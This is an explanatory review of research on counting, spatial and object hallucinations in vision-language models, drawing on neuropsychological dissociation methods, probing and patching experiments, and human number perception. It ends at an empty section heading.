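# Whether counting, spatial and object errors in vision-language models have separate causes

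## The three kinds of error and how separate causes are shown

Vision-language models, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the open LLaVA models, take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about camera images. Some of the answers plainly contradict the picture. Researchers call these answers hallucinations, a term that covers many kinds of error.

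Suppose a photograph shows a desk with five pencils, a lamp to the left of a laptop, and no computer mouse. A model might answer that there are four pencils, that the lamp is to the right of the laptop, and that a mouse lies beside it. Answering four is a counting error, a wrong number for objects that are in the image. The misplaced lamp is a spatial error, a wrong statement about where an object is or how two objects are positioned relative to each other. The mouse is a fabrication, which is one kind of object error. Another kind is an omission: *DO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing object errors to their sources, notes that models sometimes deny objects in plain view. Omissions have been studied less, partly because people mind them less, according to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024).

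If counting, spatial and object errors share one cause, a single fix should reduce all three. If their causes are separate, a model that no longer reports a mouse that isn't in the image may still miscount the pencils that are, and a test of object errors alone won't detect the miscounting.

### From the image to the answer

The usual design joins three parts that developers trained separately: a vision encoder, an interface and a language model. One example is LLaVA-1.5, on which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) based their experiments in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*. Its encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and turns it into 576 vectors, called visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the token for a piece of the lamp's base also contains some information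 about its surroundings.

A small network called the projector then converts the visual tokens into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, so the image and question form one sequence. In each layer, small components called attention heads move information between tokens. A head might, for instance, carry information from the patches around the lamp to the word "lamp" in the question. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Some models replace the projector with a fixed set of learned queries that collect information from the encoder. Fuyu-8B, one of the models that Bai and colleagues describe, has no separate encoder and passes the patches through a single linear step.

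The token sequence doesn't mark where one pencil ends and the next begins. A pencil may cover a dozen tokens, and two crossed pencils may share one. To count them, a model has to work out which objects the patches show and then how many there are. The lamp question requires finding two objects, locating each, comparing their positions and choosing the right word. The mouse question needs only some evidence of a mouse somewhere in the grid, but the language model also draws on what it learned from text, before it received any images, about what people keep on desks. All three questions start from the same 576 vectors. The processing may diverge soon afterwards, but experiments are needed to show whether it does, and where.

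### Where a wrong count belongs

Published classifications of hallucination disagree on where counting belongs, so we cannot infer the causes of the errors from them.

Bai and colleagues sort errors into category, attribute and relation. They class a wrong count as an attribute error, along with errors of colour and shape, and note that others give it a class of its own. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats number as an attribute. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) treats number as basic information about objects, like their identity and location, and uses "attributes" for properties such as colour and posture. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives miscounting its own label, separate from invention and mischaracterization,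 and *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests existence, counting, attribute and position as four parallel tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) puts its 131 counting questions under "grounding", together with 33 questions about abstract concepts.

Some schemes mainly divide errors into perception and reasoning, with counting and spatial errors falling into both categories. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) places counts under perception, arithmetic under reasoning, and spatial errors under both. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a taxonomy from an earlier benchmark that treats a plain count as perception and a comparison of two quantities as reasoning. It also treats the position of a single object as perception and the arrangement of several objects as reasoning. The misplaced lamp is therefore a relation error for Bai, a scene-level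 error for Chen and a reasoning error for Jin.

Even people using the same labelling scheme cannot always tell which label fits an error. Jin and colleagues had three annotators check the labels on 100 samples, and pairs of annotators agreed between 66% and 76% of the time. They typically disagreed about the type of error, such as whether a wrong number came from misreading a quantity or from a mistake in calculation. The answer alone does not show the cause. If a model answers "four pencils" when there are five, the encoder may have merged two pencils into one, or the language model may have received all five and lost one while producing the answer.

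Chen and colleagues order errors by the scale of the visual content involved, and Mickus and colleagues kept their list short so that annotators could apply it reliably to stretches of text. Neither aim requires each class of error to have its own cause. Jin and colleagues do claim that different types come from fundamentally different mechanisms, but the work they cite, by Mishra and colleagues, is about language models. A text-only result cannot show that miscounting objects in an image and inventing them have different causes.

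### What it would mean to share a cause

"The same cause" can mean at least three things. Two errors may arise at the same stage of processing, for example because the encoder loses fine detail before the language model receives anything. They may involve the same internal components, such as a particular group of attention heads. Or they may come from the same source in the training data.

Errors can share a cause in the training data even if different attention heads produce them. Bai and colleagues describe a tendency to answer "yes" to whatever the question proposes, which they connect with training conversations that almost always describe what is in the picture and rarely call for a "no". That gap in the data could produce a wrong "yes" to "Is there a mouse?", "Are there four pencils?" and "Is the lamp on the right?", even if different heads handle the three questions. It is just as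 possible for one set of heads to produce errors that come from two unrelated faults in the training data.

Stage is the loosest of the three senses, because an error in one stage can cause errors in another. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) divides a model's layers into perception layers and reasoning layers and describes a distinct failure for each. But it also describes how the two failures compound, with poor perception giving reasoning false premises and unstable reasoning enlarging small perceptual faults. The same kind of error can also occur in more than one stage. When Huang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 14 models on 1,340 questions, spatial mistakes were the most common subtype of both perception and reasoning errors. However, a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

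### Dissociation

Neurologists faced this problem long ago in people with brain injuries, and *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) describes their method. A single dissociation occurs when damage to one region disrupts one ability but leaves another intact. If damage to a second region does the reverse, the two results form a double dissociation, a term Damasceno credits to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In the textbook example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding language.

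In a model, the equivalent of an injury can be switching off a part, blurring the image, or changing the training data. The numbers below are invented.

| State of the model | Correct counts | Correct left/right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Part A switched off | 55% | 89% |
| Part B switched off | 88% | 60% |

The first two rows alone show a single dissociation, which is not enough to conclude that part A does the counting. Both tasks could draw on one common resource, with counting needing more of it. Suppose the intact model has 10 units of this resource, counting needs 8, and left/right needs 5. Any damage that leaves 6 or 7 units would then ruin counting and spare left/right. Damasceno gives the same warning about patients.

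Published results often show only that models do worse on some kinds of question than on others. *Before the Token Commits* (2026) tested models that fill in a whole answer over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. Accuracy reached 90% on whether an object exists but was much lower on counting and relations, falling to 56% for one model, MMaDA-Base. When the correct answer was no, that model still answered yes to 64% of the counting questions and 62% of the relation questions. A conventional word-by-word model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, showed the same pattern. Either separate causes or a difference in difficulty would produce this gap. Some of it may also reflect how readily a model answers yes (its criterion) rather than how well it can tell yes from no (its sensitivity).

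The second and third rows of the table together rule out a single common resource *s*, however hard or easy the tasks are, if accuracy on each task never falls when *s* grows. Counting rises from 55% in the second row to 88% in the third, so *s* must have grown. Left/right accuracy then could not have fallen, yet it went from 89% to 60%. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) proves this point for measures of visual awareness, and the proof also applies here.

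The proof works only if the resource affects both tasks in the same direction, which is not always the case. A stronger tendency to give the usual answer raises scores on questions where that answer is right and lowers them where it is wrong. If the counting questions happen to show ordinary scenes and the spatial questions odd ones, this one cause can raise the counting score while lowering the spatial score.

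A double dissociation also does not prove that the model has a counting part and a spatial part. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which networks that spread their work over many units, with no separable modules, produce double dissociations. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, a simulation with no dedicated stores reproduced the double dissociation seen in people between memory for words and memory for places, which many psychologists had taken as a sign of two stores. It did so mainly by assuming that the tasks encode different features. A double dissociation does rule out the possibility that the two tasks differ only in how much they need of one common quantity.

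Wang and colleagues found something close to a double dissociation in real models. They built models with different vision encoders, showed each an image with a true caption and with a caption containing one planted error, and recorded a mistake whenever the model gave the false caption the higher probability. Models with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with texts, made fewer mistakes about which objects were present, while models with DINOv2, which keeps more fine detail, did better on colour and actions. Difficulty alone does not explain why each encoder did better on different errors. However, the reversal is between presence and colour, so it does not establish whether errors about number and position have separate causes. Changing the encoder also changes both the components and the training history, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

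### When errors rise and fall together

The opposite finding, that error rates rise and fall together, is no easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues measured how often many models hallucinate about existence, attributes and relations. LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B did so on 24%, 42% and 38% of questions, respectively, and GPT-5 on 14%, 21% and 32%. The three rates will correlate across enough pairs like this one, but possibly only because some models are larger and better trained, and so better at everything.

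The same data include exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash was close to GPT-5 on attributes, at 22%, but no better than the LLaVA model on relations, at 40%. This is weak evidence that attribute and relation errors are partly independent, since each relation score is based on only about 200 questions. The attribute score also combines number with colour, size and other properties, so it doesn't support any conclusion about counting in particular.

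Injuries that impair several abilities at once are also hard to interpret, because the abilities may share a mechanism or may only depend on neighbouring parts of the brain. Damasceno describes patients with damage to a region of the left parietal lobe who have trouble with subtraction, with telling left from right, and with sentences that depend on words like "above" and "between". Damasceno's explanation is that all of these abilities rely on spatial reasoning, but Damasceno also notes that natural lesions usually damage several structures. Switching off a whole layer of a model can likewise impair abilities that don't share a mechanism.

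### Looking inside a model

Models are easier to study than patients because researchers can inspect their internals, damage them precisely and then restore them. Researchers mainly use three methods.

Researchers use probing to test what information a model's internal states contain. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity such as the number of pencils from the states at a given layer. If the probe is right where the model's own answer is wrong, the number was available at that layer and later processing failed to use it. A successful probe does not show that the model ever uses the number.

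Researchers use ablation to find out what a task needs. They switch off part of the model, or remove part of its input, and measure which abilities suffer. Ablation is the closest counterpart to a brain lesion and has the same problem with task difficulty described above. An ablation that harms counting is therefore much stronger evidence of separate causes when another ablation harms only spatial answers.

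Researchers use activation patching to find which internal state carries a model's answer. They run the model on two images that differ in one respect, such as showing four pencils or five, then copy the internal state at one place in the model from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from five to four, that state carried the difference.

### Three positions

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the causes are separate. They suggest that errors may come from failures in distinct visual skills, with invented objects resulting from failures in detection and wrong spatial relations from failures in localization. If they are right, there should be double dissociations between every pair of error types, and a remedy for one type should leave the others mostly unchanged.

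The opposite view is that a single fault causes all three kinds of error. Candidates include a bias towards what is usual in such scenes and a failure of binding (keeping each feature attached to the right object). If this view is right, anything that weakens the fault should reduce counting, spatial and object errors together, though perhaps by different amounts. Apparent dissociations should also disappear once the tasks are equally hard and bias answers in the same direction.

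An intermediate position is that the three kinds of error arise from processing that is shared early on and separate later. Damage to the encoder or the projector would then hurt performance on all three tasks, while switching off particular heads in the language model could hurt one and spare the others. Counting and spatial answers might also share processing for longer than either does with judging whether an object is present.

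## Counting: an experiment with Go boards, set beside human number perception

Counting errors are the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because we can calculate how far a wrong count is from the right one. If a picture shows five pencils, answering six is a smaller error than answering twelve. Psychologists have long used the size and pattern of such errors to work out how people perceive number, and their findings help in judging what goes wrong when a model miscounts.

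### How people perceive number

Adults who see one to four items can name the number quickly and almost never get it wrong. Psychologists call this subitizing. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* (Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami, 2008) traces the observation to Jevons, who reported in 1871 that he could tell the number of beans in a box without error if there were no more than four. Earlier measurements collected in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker, 2023) show that each extra item within this range adds only 50 to 80 milliseconds to the response time. Beyond four, people usually start counting one by one, and each item adds 250 to 350 milliseconds.

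When a display disappears before people can count the items, they estimate, and their estimates vary more as the number grows. Under Weber's law, the spread is proportional to the number. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, flashed coloured dots for half a second and asked people how many there were. For 6 to 28 dots, the standard deviation of the answers grew by 0.15 to 0.31 per dot, depending on the condition. For one to four dots of a single colour, the error rate was below 3%.

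Weber's law alone cannot produce both results. Suppose that estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true number N, with a standard deviation of 0.15N, and that people report the nearest whole number. They are right whenever the estimate falls within half a unit of N. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of this is

P(exact) = 2Φ(0.5 / 0.15N) − 1

| Number of items | Standard deviation | Exact answers |
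|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 32% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 13% |

The formula gives 60% accuracy for four items, but people get at least 97% right. It would match their accuracy only if the standard deviation at four items were about 0.06N, well under half of what the same people show with larger sets.

This extra precision depends on attention. Liu's participants lost it when the display included dots of a second colour. Their error rates for one to four dots rose to between 8% and 37%, and knowing the target colour in advance did not prevent the loss. A second colour barely affected their estimates of larger sets if they knew the target beforehand. But they could still subitize among distractors when the target stayed the same for a whole block of trials, for example red dots among green bars. Vetter and colleagues diverted attention by having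 14 people watch for a colour at the centre of the screen while judging how many high-contrast patches surrounded it. Accuracy for one to four patches fell when people had to detect red, and fell further when they had to detect a particular combination of colour and position.

Psychologists disagree about whether subitizing is a separate mechanism from estimation. In a later experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people which of two small sets was larger (*Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*). People made no errors when the sets appeared one after the other. When both appeared together, errors became more common as the ratio of the two numbers approached one, as they do with large sets. People who were efficient at comparing small sets shown together also tended to be efficient with sets of 6 to 32 (a correlation of 0.76). For small sets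 shown in sequence, the correlation was 0.36 and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that people have two systems and that estimation takes over whenever subitizing fails.

Vetter and colleagues favour a single mechanism. When their participants had no other task, the spread of their answers grew in proportion to the number of patches, from one to eight. They connect this with earlier work by Ross, who put the spread at about 25% of the number. But with that spread, people would give the exact answer for four items only 38% of the time, so it cannot explain their higher accuracy with a few dots of one colour.

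Cheyette and Piantadosi proposed a more flexible single-mechanism account in 2020. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this line of work as attributing the change near four to a trade-off between precision, viewing time and how often each number occurs in the environment. One system with limited capacity could then be exact for small numbers, which are common, and approximate for large ones. Gosling and colleagues cite studies that link subitizing and counting to damage in different brain regions. These studies do not settle whether small and large numbers share a mechanism, because the single-mechanism accounts concern estimation, which is a different activity from counting one by one.

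### The Go-board experiment

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide counting into three stages. A model has to tell the objects apart (individuation), represent how many there are (magnitude awareness) and turn that quantity into a number it can write (symbolic mapping). To find out which stage fails, they trained a very small vision-language model from scratch, which gave them control over every training image.

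The images showed Go boards of 19 by 19 positions, with black stones to count and white stones to ignore. The number of white stones differed from the number of black stones by up to 30, so a model could not infer the answer from the total area the stones covered. Each stone was the size of one image patch, so the encoder produced one visual token per position, 361 in all.

The model's language part first learned to count a given letter in strings of text, up to 99. The whole model then learned to count black stones, but only on boards with at most 49. Training on text counting continued alongside so the model would not lose that ability. By the end it could write every number up to 99, but its training had never paired an image with a number above 49.

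The model was always right with up to 49 stones and never right with 50 or more, although it still counted letters perfectly up to 99.

To check whether the encoder had lost track of the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a probe on its output. For the token z at one board position, the probe f returns 1 if it detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. They added up the results over the board and called the sum the hidden number:

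N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Suppose a board has 75 black stones, the probe reads a hidden number of 75, and the model answers 49. The "vision gap" between the hidden and true numbers is 0, and the "language gap" between the hidden number and the answer is 26. The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet the vision gap stayed almost at zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50. They conclude that the model could still individuate the stones.

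A comparison task tested magnitude awareness. The model received a board and a string of letters and had to answer whether the number of stones equalled the number of target letters. Again, no training board had more than 49 stones. Accuracy stayed above 70% for 50 to 99 stones, though it began to decline within that range, and fell to chance (50%) from 100 stones on.

Next they tested whether the tokens the probe had identified as stones determine the model's count. On boards with up to 49 stones, they hid the tokens of one to five black stones from the model's attention. With one to three stones hidden, the answer dropped by exactly that number almost every time. With five hidden, it dropped by five in about three-quarters of cases.

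Finally, Pang and colleagues switched off attention heads in the language part of the model one after another to find the smallest set that each task needed. In 74% of cases, counting stones and counting letters shared no necessary heads. They infer that the model represents number separately for images and text, with no shared scale. They call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis and attribute the failure to symbolic mapping.

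### How far the experiment locates the fault

The masking test is strong evidence that the small model counts by using the tokens of individual stones. But it covers only boards the model counts correctly, so it doesn't show what happens to those tokens on a board with 75 stones.

The hidden number is weaker evidence than it appears. Deciding whether one patch contains a black stone is no harder on a crowded board than on an empty one, so a probe that works at 49 stones should also work at 120. The probe picks out the black stones and the researchers add them up, much as an external counting tool would, whereas the model has to do both itself. A correct hidden number shows that the encoder preserved each stone, but not that any part of the model represented the total. The model could therefore fail at selecting or adding the stones, before it has a total to put into words.

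Only the comparison task addresses this possibility, and it is much easier than counting. Guessing scores 50% on average, so a model that can reliably answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 70%. Rough estimates of quantity may be enough to reach that score, particularly if the unequal pairs differ by a lot. The result also fits poorly with two unconnected representations of number, because matching 75 stones to 75 letters better than chance requires some connection between them.

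The language part has four attention heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, two tasks would have no head in common 75% of the time. A figure of 74% is therefore weak evidence of separate machinery unless each task needed more than one head.

The wrong answers were mostly 49, 5, 6 or nothing at all. Pang and colleagues interpret this as falling back on memorized numbers, but the answers of 5 and 6 may have another cause. The model writes numbers digit by digit, and no board in its image training had 50 or more stones, so an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended there. For boards with 50 to 69 stones, it may have written the correct first digit and then stopped, as it had learned to do. If so, answers of 5 should come mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, and answers of 6 from boards with 60 to 69.

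The small model's failures may not explain ordinary counting errors. It failed on numbers that were deliberately left out of its training data, whereas a commercial model that miscounts five pencils was trained on plenty of images of five things.

Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that Alibaba trained on a very large dataset. They used boards of 6 by 6 positions with up to 20 black stones, and asked the model to write out its count row by row before answering. Accuracy dropped steeply beyond five stones and approached zero by 15, whereas accuracy on letters stayed above 50%. The hidden number was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes remained over 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model and became slightly less accurate in the last 20 or so.

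This brings the finding closer to models that people use, but it comes from one model, which Pang and colleagues chose because other open models failed even with fewer than ten stones. The display probably contributed to the collapse as well. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gave between 67% and 92% correct answers with one to nine objects on a plain white background. The Go boards add white stones that the model must ignore. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, asked seven models to count magenta circles and found that adding red circles of the same size lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Failure to select the right objects is therefore a plausible separate source of error, and it cannot be detected from the hidden number.

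### Correct counts inside other models

Alghisi and colleagues avoided the problem of adding up a probe's outputs by training probes on a single vector, the state of the last token in the last layer, from which the model produces its answer. If a probe succeeds, that vector encodes the total. They showed the models one to nine coloured shapes. The probe for LLaVA-OneVision was nearly perfect, about 30 points more accurate than the model's own answers. The other models they probed showed a similar pattern.

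They then retrained only the output layer, which converts that vector into probabilities for words. Across five models, accuracy on shapes rose by 17 points to 78%. After separate retraining on photographs, accuracy on photographs rose by 4.5 points to 62%. Retraining therefore removed about 44% of the errors on shapes but only 11% of those on photographs. The output layer causes some counting errors, but most errors on photographs either arise earlier or need a more extensive repair.

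LLaVA-OneVision reached 81% on shapes after retraining, well below its probe. The probe may have had an easier test. Alghisi and colleagues used the same arrangements of objects for all 24 combinations of shape and colour. Unless they kept each arrangement in only the training data or only the test data, the probe could have succeeded by recognising arrangements it had been trained on in another colour. They tested the output layer on positions and combinations of shape and colour that were not in its training data, so its smaller improvement is more trustworthy.

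Che and colleagues object more generally that, with such simple images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the model has processed the input. When all the objects are the same size, the total area they cover is enough to determine how many there are.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, designed a benchmark that separates number from area and density. Its 10,800 images each show 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. In one condition the total area stays fixed, so the objects get smaller as their number rises. In another the objects stay within an outline of roughly constant length, so the group gets denser. Neither condition lowered the accuracy of the seven models they tested, which is good evidence that the models' answers do not simply follow area or density.

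Fu and colleagues' probes are harder to interpret. The probes could decode number from early layers of the vision encoder in both strong and weak models, which diverged only in the later layers of the language model. This agrees with Pang's conclusion that the encoder is not the main problem. However, the probes were trained on coloured dots of a fixed size, so total dot area rose with number. The probes may have picked up area in the early layers, even though the models' final answers don't depend on it.

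El-Shangiti and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the question in four models, using images with one to nine objects. Most types of probe recovered the true number well, and on Qwen3-VL-8B they were close to perfect. Probes for the true number peaked in earlier layers than probes for the number the model was about to give. Other probes predicted whether the answer would be wrong, and did so very reliably for the two InternVL2 models. The objects in these images also had a fixed size. Larger numbers also produce more errors, so a probe can predict many of the errors from the number alone.

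### Whether the model uses a count that a probe can read

To test whether the directions found by their probes affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the model's internal state as it ran, a technique called steering. If an image showed five objects and the model answered four, for example, they ran it again and added a multiple of w₅ − w₄ to its state, where w₅ and w₄ are the directions the probe associates with five and four objects. On images with mixed colours and shapes, this raised the accuracy of InternVL2-1B, the only model they steered, from about 27% to 46%. On two of the three other image sets, accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. Adding random vectors did not help and often lowered accuracy.

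The probe's directions therefore influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose the vector, and steering a model towards the right answer can raise its accuracy even if its own state contains no trace of that answer. If steering towards wrong numbers worked equally well, the vectors would be a general way to set the output, and the improvement would not be evidence of a hidden correct count.

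El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried a correction that does not require the true count at test time. When the error probe predicted a mistake, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, is little evidence that the probe helped, because asking again about every image raised accuracy slightly more. For InternVL2-1B on the same images, asking again every time lowered accuracy by 3 points, while asking only when the probe predicted a mistake raised it by 5. This suggests that InternVL2-1B's state contained usable information that was not reflected in its first answer.

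Activation patching gives the clearest evidence about which states a model uses. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots, then copied Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal states for one image into its processing of the other. In roughly the first 15 of the model's 28 layers, the answer followed the states of the image tokens. After that, their influence fell sharply and the last token of the prompt became the main influence, with its greatest effect at layer 23. The number thus moves from many visual tokens into a single token before the model writes it. This describes how the model arrives at a count, but a miscount could begin before, during or after the transfer.

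Of the model's 784 attention heads, 43 had a substantial effect on counting. Some in the middle layers attend to the objects and pass on information about number, while others in later layers attend mostly to text and produce something close to the final answer. Che and colleagues also converted the output of individual heads into words. One head in a late layer yields "1" whenever the image contains any object, and they call it an existence detector. If that head also determined whether a model reports a computer mouse that isn't there, counting and object errors would share a component. But the label is based on the words decoded from the head's output, and the head is not among the 20 most important for counting. A direct test would be to switch it off while asking about absent objects.

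They found more overlap when they compared the most important attention heads for several tasks, including spatial relations, general questions about images, and mathematics. Counting shared more than a third of its heads with the tasks that need more reasoning, but very few with colour recognition. Training Qwen2.5-VL only to count dots and polygons, with some additional tuning of its attention, raised its counting accuracy on computer-generated photographs from 73% to 85% and its scores on three general benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points. Both findings suggest some shared processing. However, the shared heads may do something that nearly every question requires, such as moving information from the image to the place where the answer begins.

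Counting seems to have at least one source of error of its own. The repair by Alghisi and colleagues targeted the last step, in which the model outputs a number, and questions about left and right or the presence of a mouse don't require a number. On photographs, this source accounts for only a small part of the errors they measured. The rest could come from faults that also affect spatial and object answers.

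### Whether models subitize

Several of these authors compare their models' performance on small numbers to subitizing. Che and colleagues projected the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL onto two dimensions and found separate clusters for one, two, three and four dots, with larger numbers overlapping. But Weber's law predicts the same pattern without treating small numbers differently, because two dots are twice as many as one, whereas nine are only an eighth more than eight.

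Fu and colleagues report that their four stronger models averaged 95% for one to four objects, near human levels. The models chose from a list of options, and the chance score of about 8% fits a list of the twelve numbers in the benchmark (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100). We can compare the models with a hypothetical observer who cannot subitize, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10% of the true number, and who picks the option nearest each estimate.

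| True number | Four stronger models | Observer with a spread of 0.1N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 92% |
| 5 to 18 | 86% | 92% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | 94% |

This observer does almost as well as the models on small numbers, so the models' 95% accuracy there is only slight evidence of subitizing. The bottom row shows a clearer departure from Weber's law. The gaps between the larger options grow roughly in proportion to the numbers, so an error that grows at the same rate should not reduce accuracy much, but the models' accuracy fell to 52%. Fu and colleagues found that above 50 all the models answered too low on average, which is a bias and not just a wider scatter.

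High accuracy on small numbers is only one feature of subitizing. In people, a second colour destroys that accuracy but leaves estimates of larger sets mostly intact. A comparable experiment on a model would add distractors to images with one to four targets and to images with many, then compare how much accuracy drops in each case. Alghisi and colleagues found that distractors lowered accuracy in six of their seven models, but they averaged the results over one to nine targets, which hides any difference between small and large sets.

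The small Go-board model shows that a sharp limit can arise without a special mechanism for small numbers. It was exact up to 49 and failed at 50 because its training images stopped at 49. The limits near four or five in larger models may also reflect their training data. In Pixmo-Count, a public dataset of 38,000 images for training and testing models on counting, the average image has 3.7 objects to count. If small numbers are as common in the rest of the training data, models have had far more training on them than on large numbers. The models' precision would then depend on how often each number occurs, as in Cheyette and Piantadosi's account of people. Frequency can also cause errors, as when a model reports the usual number of legs for an animal pictured with one extra.

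## Spatial relations: relating two objects without locating them

A person can see that a lamp is to the left of a laptop without knowing how far apart they are. Psychologists call "left of", "above" and "inside" categorical relations, because each covers a range of positions. Coordinate relations specify exact distances, such as "two metres away". Van der Ham, Duijndam and colleagues (2012), in *Retinotopic Mapping of Categorical and Coordinate Spatial Relation Processing*, cite evidence that the left half of the brain is usually better at processing categorical relations and the right half is usually better at processing coordinate relations. This suggests that the brain processes the two kinds of relation with at least partly separate systems.

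If models also separate locating objects from relating them, a model could be wrong about where the lamp is and still be right about which side of the laptop it is on. Spatial errors would then have more than one cause.

### How people judge relations

Van der Ham and colleagues scanned the brains of ten people while they remembered the position of a dot near a cross. In the categorical task, people judged whether a second dot was in the opposite quadrant. In the coordinate task, they judged whether it was equally far from the centre. While people waited for the second dot, activity in V3, an early visual area, was more widespread in the coordinate task than in the categorical task. However, the coordinate task required people to watch a ring around the whole cross, which could explain the wider activity without a separate system.

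Someone may see a red object and a green one without knowing which is on top. Attending to one of them reveals its colour but not whether it is above or below the other. Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri (2016), in *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?*, tested the idea that people judge such categorical relations by shifting their attention from one object to the other. If attention moves up and lands on red, red is on top. On this account, the relation depends on the direction of the shift and not its length.

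Students saw two coloured circles, one above the other, for a quarter of a second. They also had to remember four letters, which made it hard to describe the display to themselves in words. When their gaze started between the circles, 85% of first eye movements went up. They later reported the position of the top circle 86 milliseconds faster than that of the bottom one, but recognized both colours about equally fast. The account predicts this pattern, because the shift should help with the position of the circle it lands on.

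When their gaze started on one of the circles, they were no faster to report the position of the other. The predicted pattern appeared only in comparison with the colour task, where the first circle had a large advantage. Only the central displays therefore provide clear support, and a general preference for the top object could have produced the same result there. Yuan and colleagues also cite recordings of the brain's electrical activity that show attention moving between objects during simple relation judgements.

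### Removing an object's tokens

On the attention-shift account, people have to attend to the objects but don't have to measure their positions. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same is true of models. They used 614 photographs from What's Up, a benchmark of simple arrangements such as an object to the left of a chair. For each photograph, a model had to localize the target and reference objects by drawing a box around each, and choose the relation between them from four options. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and averaged the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

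They then replaced the visual tokens of one object with an average token, computed from a large collection of other images. They did this after the projector, so the encoder had already processed the whole photograph. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Tokens replaced | Target boxes | Reference boxes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
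| Target and a margin one token wide | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| As many random tokens as in the row above | 83.3% | 85.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |

Replacing the target's tokens ruined its bounding box but barely affected the model's judgment of the relation. Replacing the tokens in the margin around the target as well raised the error rate on relations from 5% to 10%, about twice the rate with random replacements. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a coarse layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries.

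The conclusion rests on this one model. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 25% of the relation questions correctly, which is chance with four options, so it showed no ability that could be lost. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached only 40%.

The result is also a single dissociation, and the two tasks differ in difficulty. A box can fail for being slightly too wide, while a left/right answer can still be correct with an error of half the photograph's width if the objects are far enough apart. Both tasks could therefore use the same information about position, with the boxes needing more of it.

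The experiment also leaves a trace of the target's position, because the average tokens form a gap exactly where the target was. The model may treat this gap as the object. The random replacements don't test this possibility because they are scattered over the photograph. A better control would add a second gap of the same shape on the other side of the reference object.

The tokens around an object may also reveal its position. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, placed three objects in a row and trained probes on the objects' tokens to read which was first, second or third. When they applied the probes to the background, the tokens above and below each object gave the same position as the object, forming a vertical strip. They then swapped tokens between images so that the left and right squares traded places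 in the order while the colours stayed the same. Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but swapping the whole strips did. The same happened in the four other models they tested.

This probably explains much of Liu's result. The target's own tokens made up about 4% of the image, so replacing them left most of the target's strip intact. The model could have judged the relation without a precise box, but it may still have read the target's location from the background and used it.

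### When and where the two tasks separate

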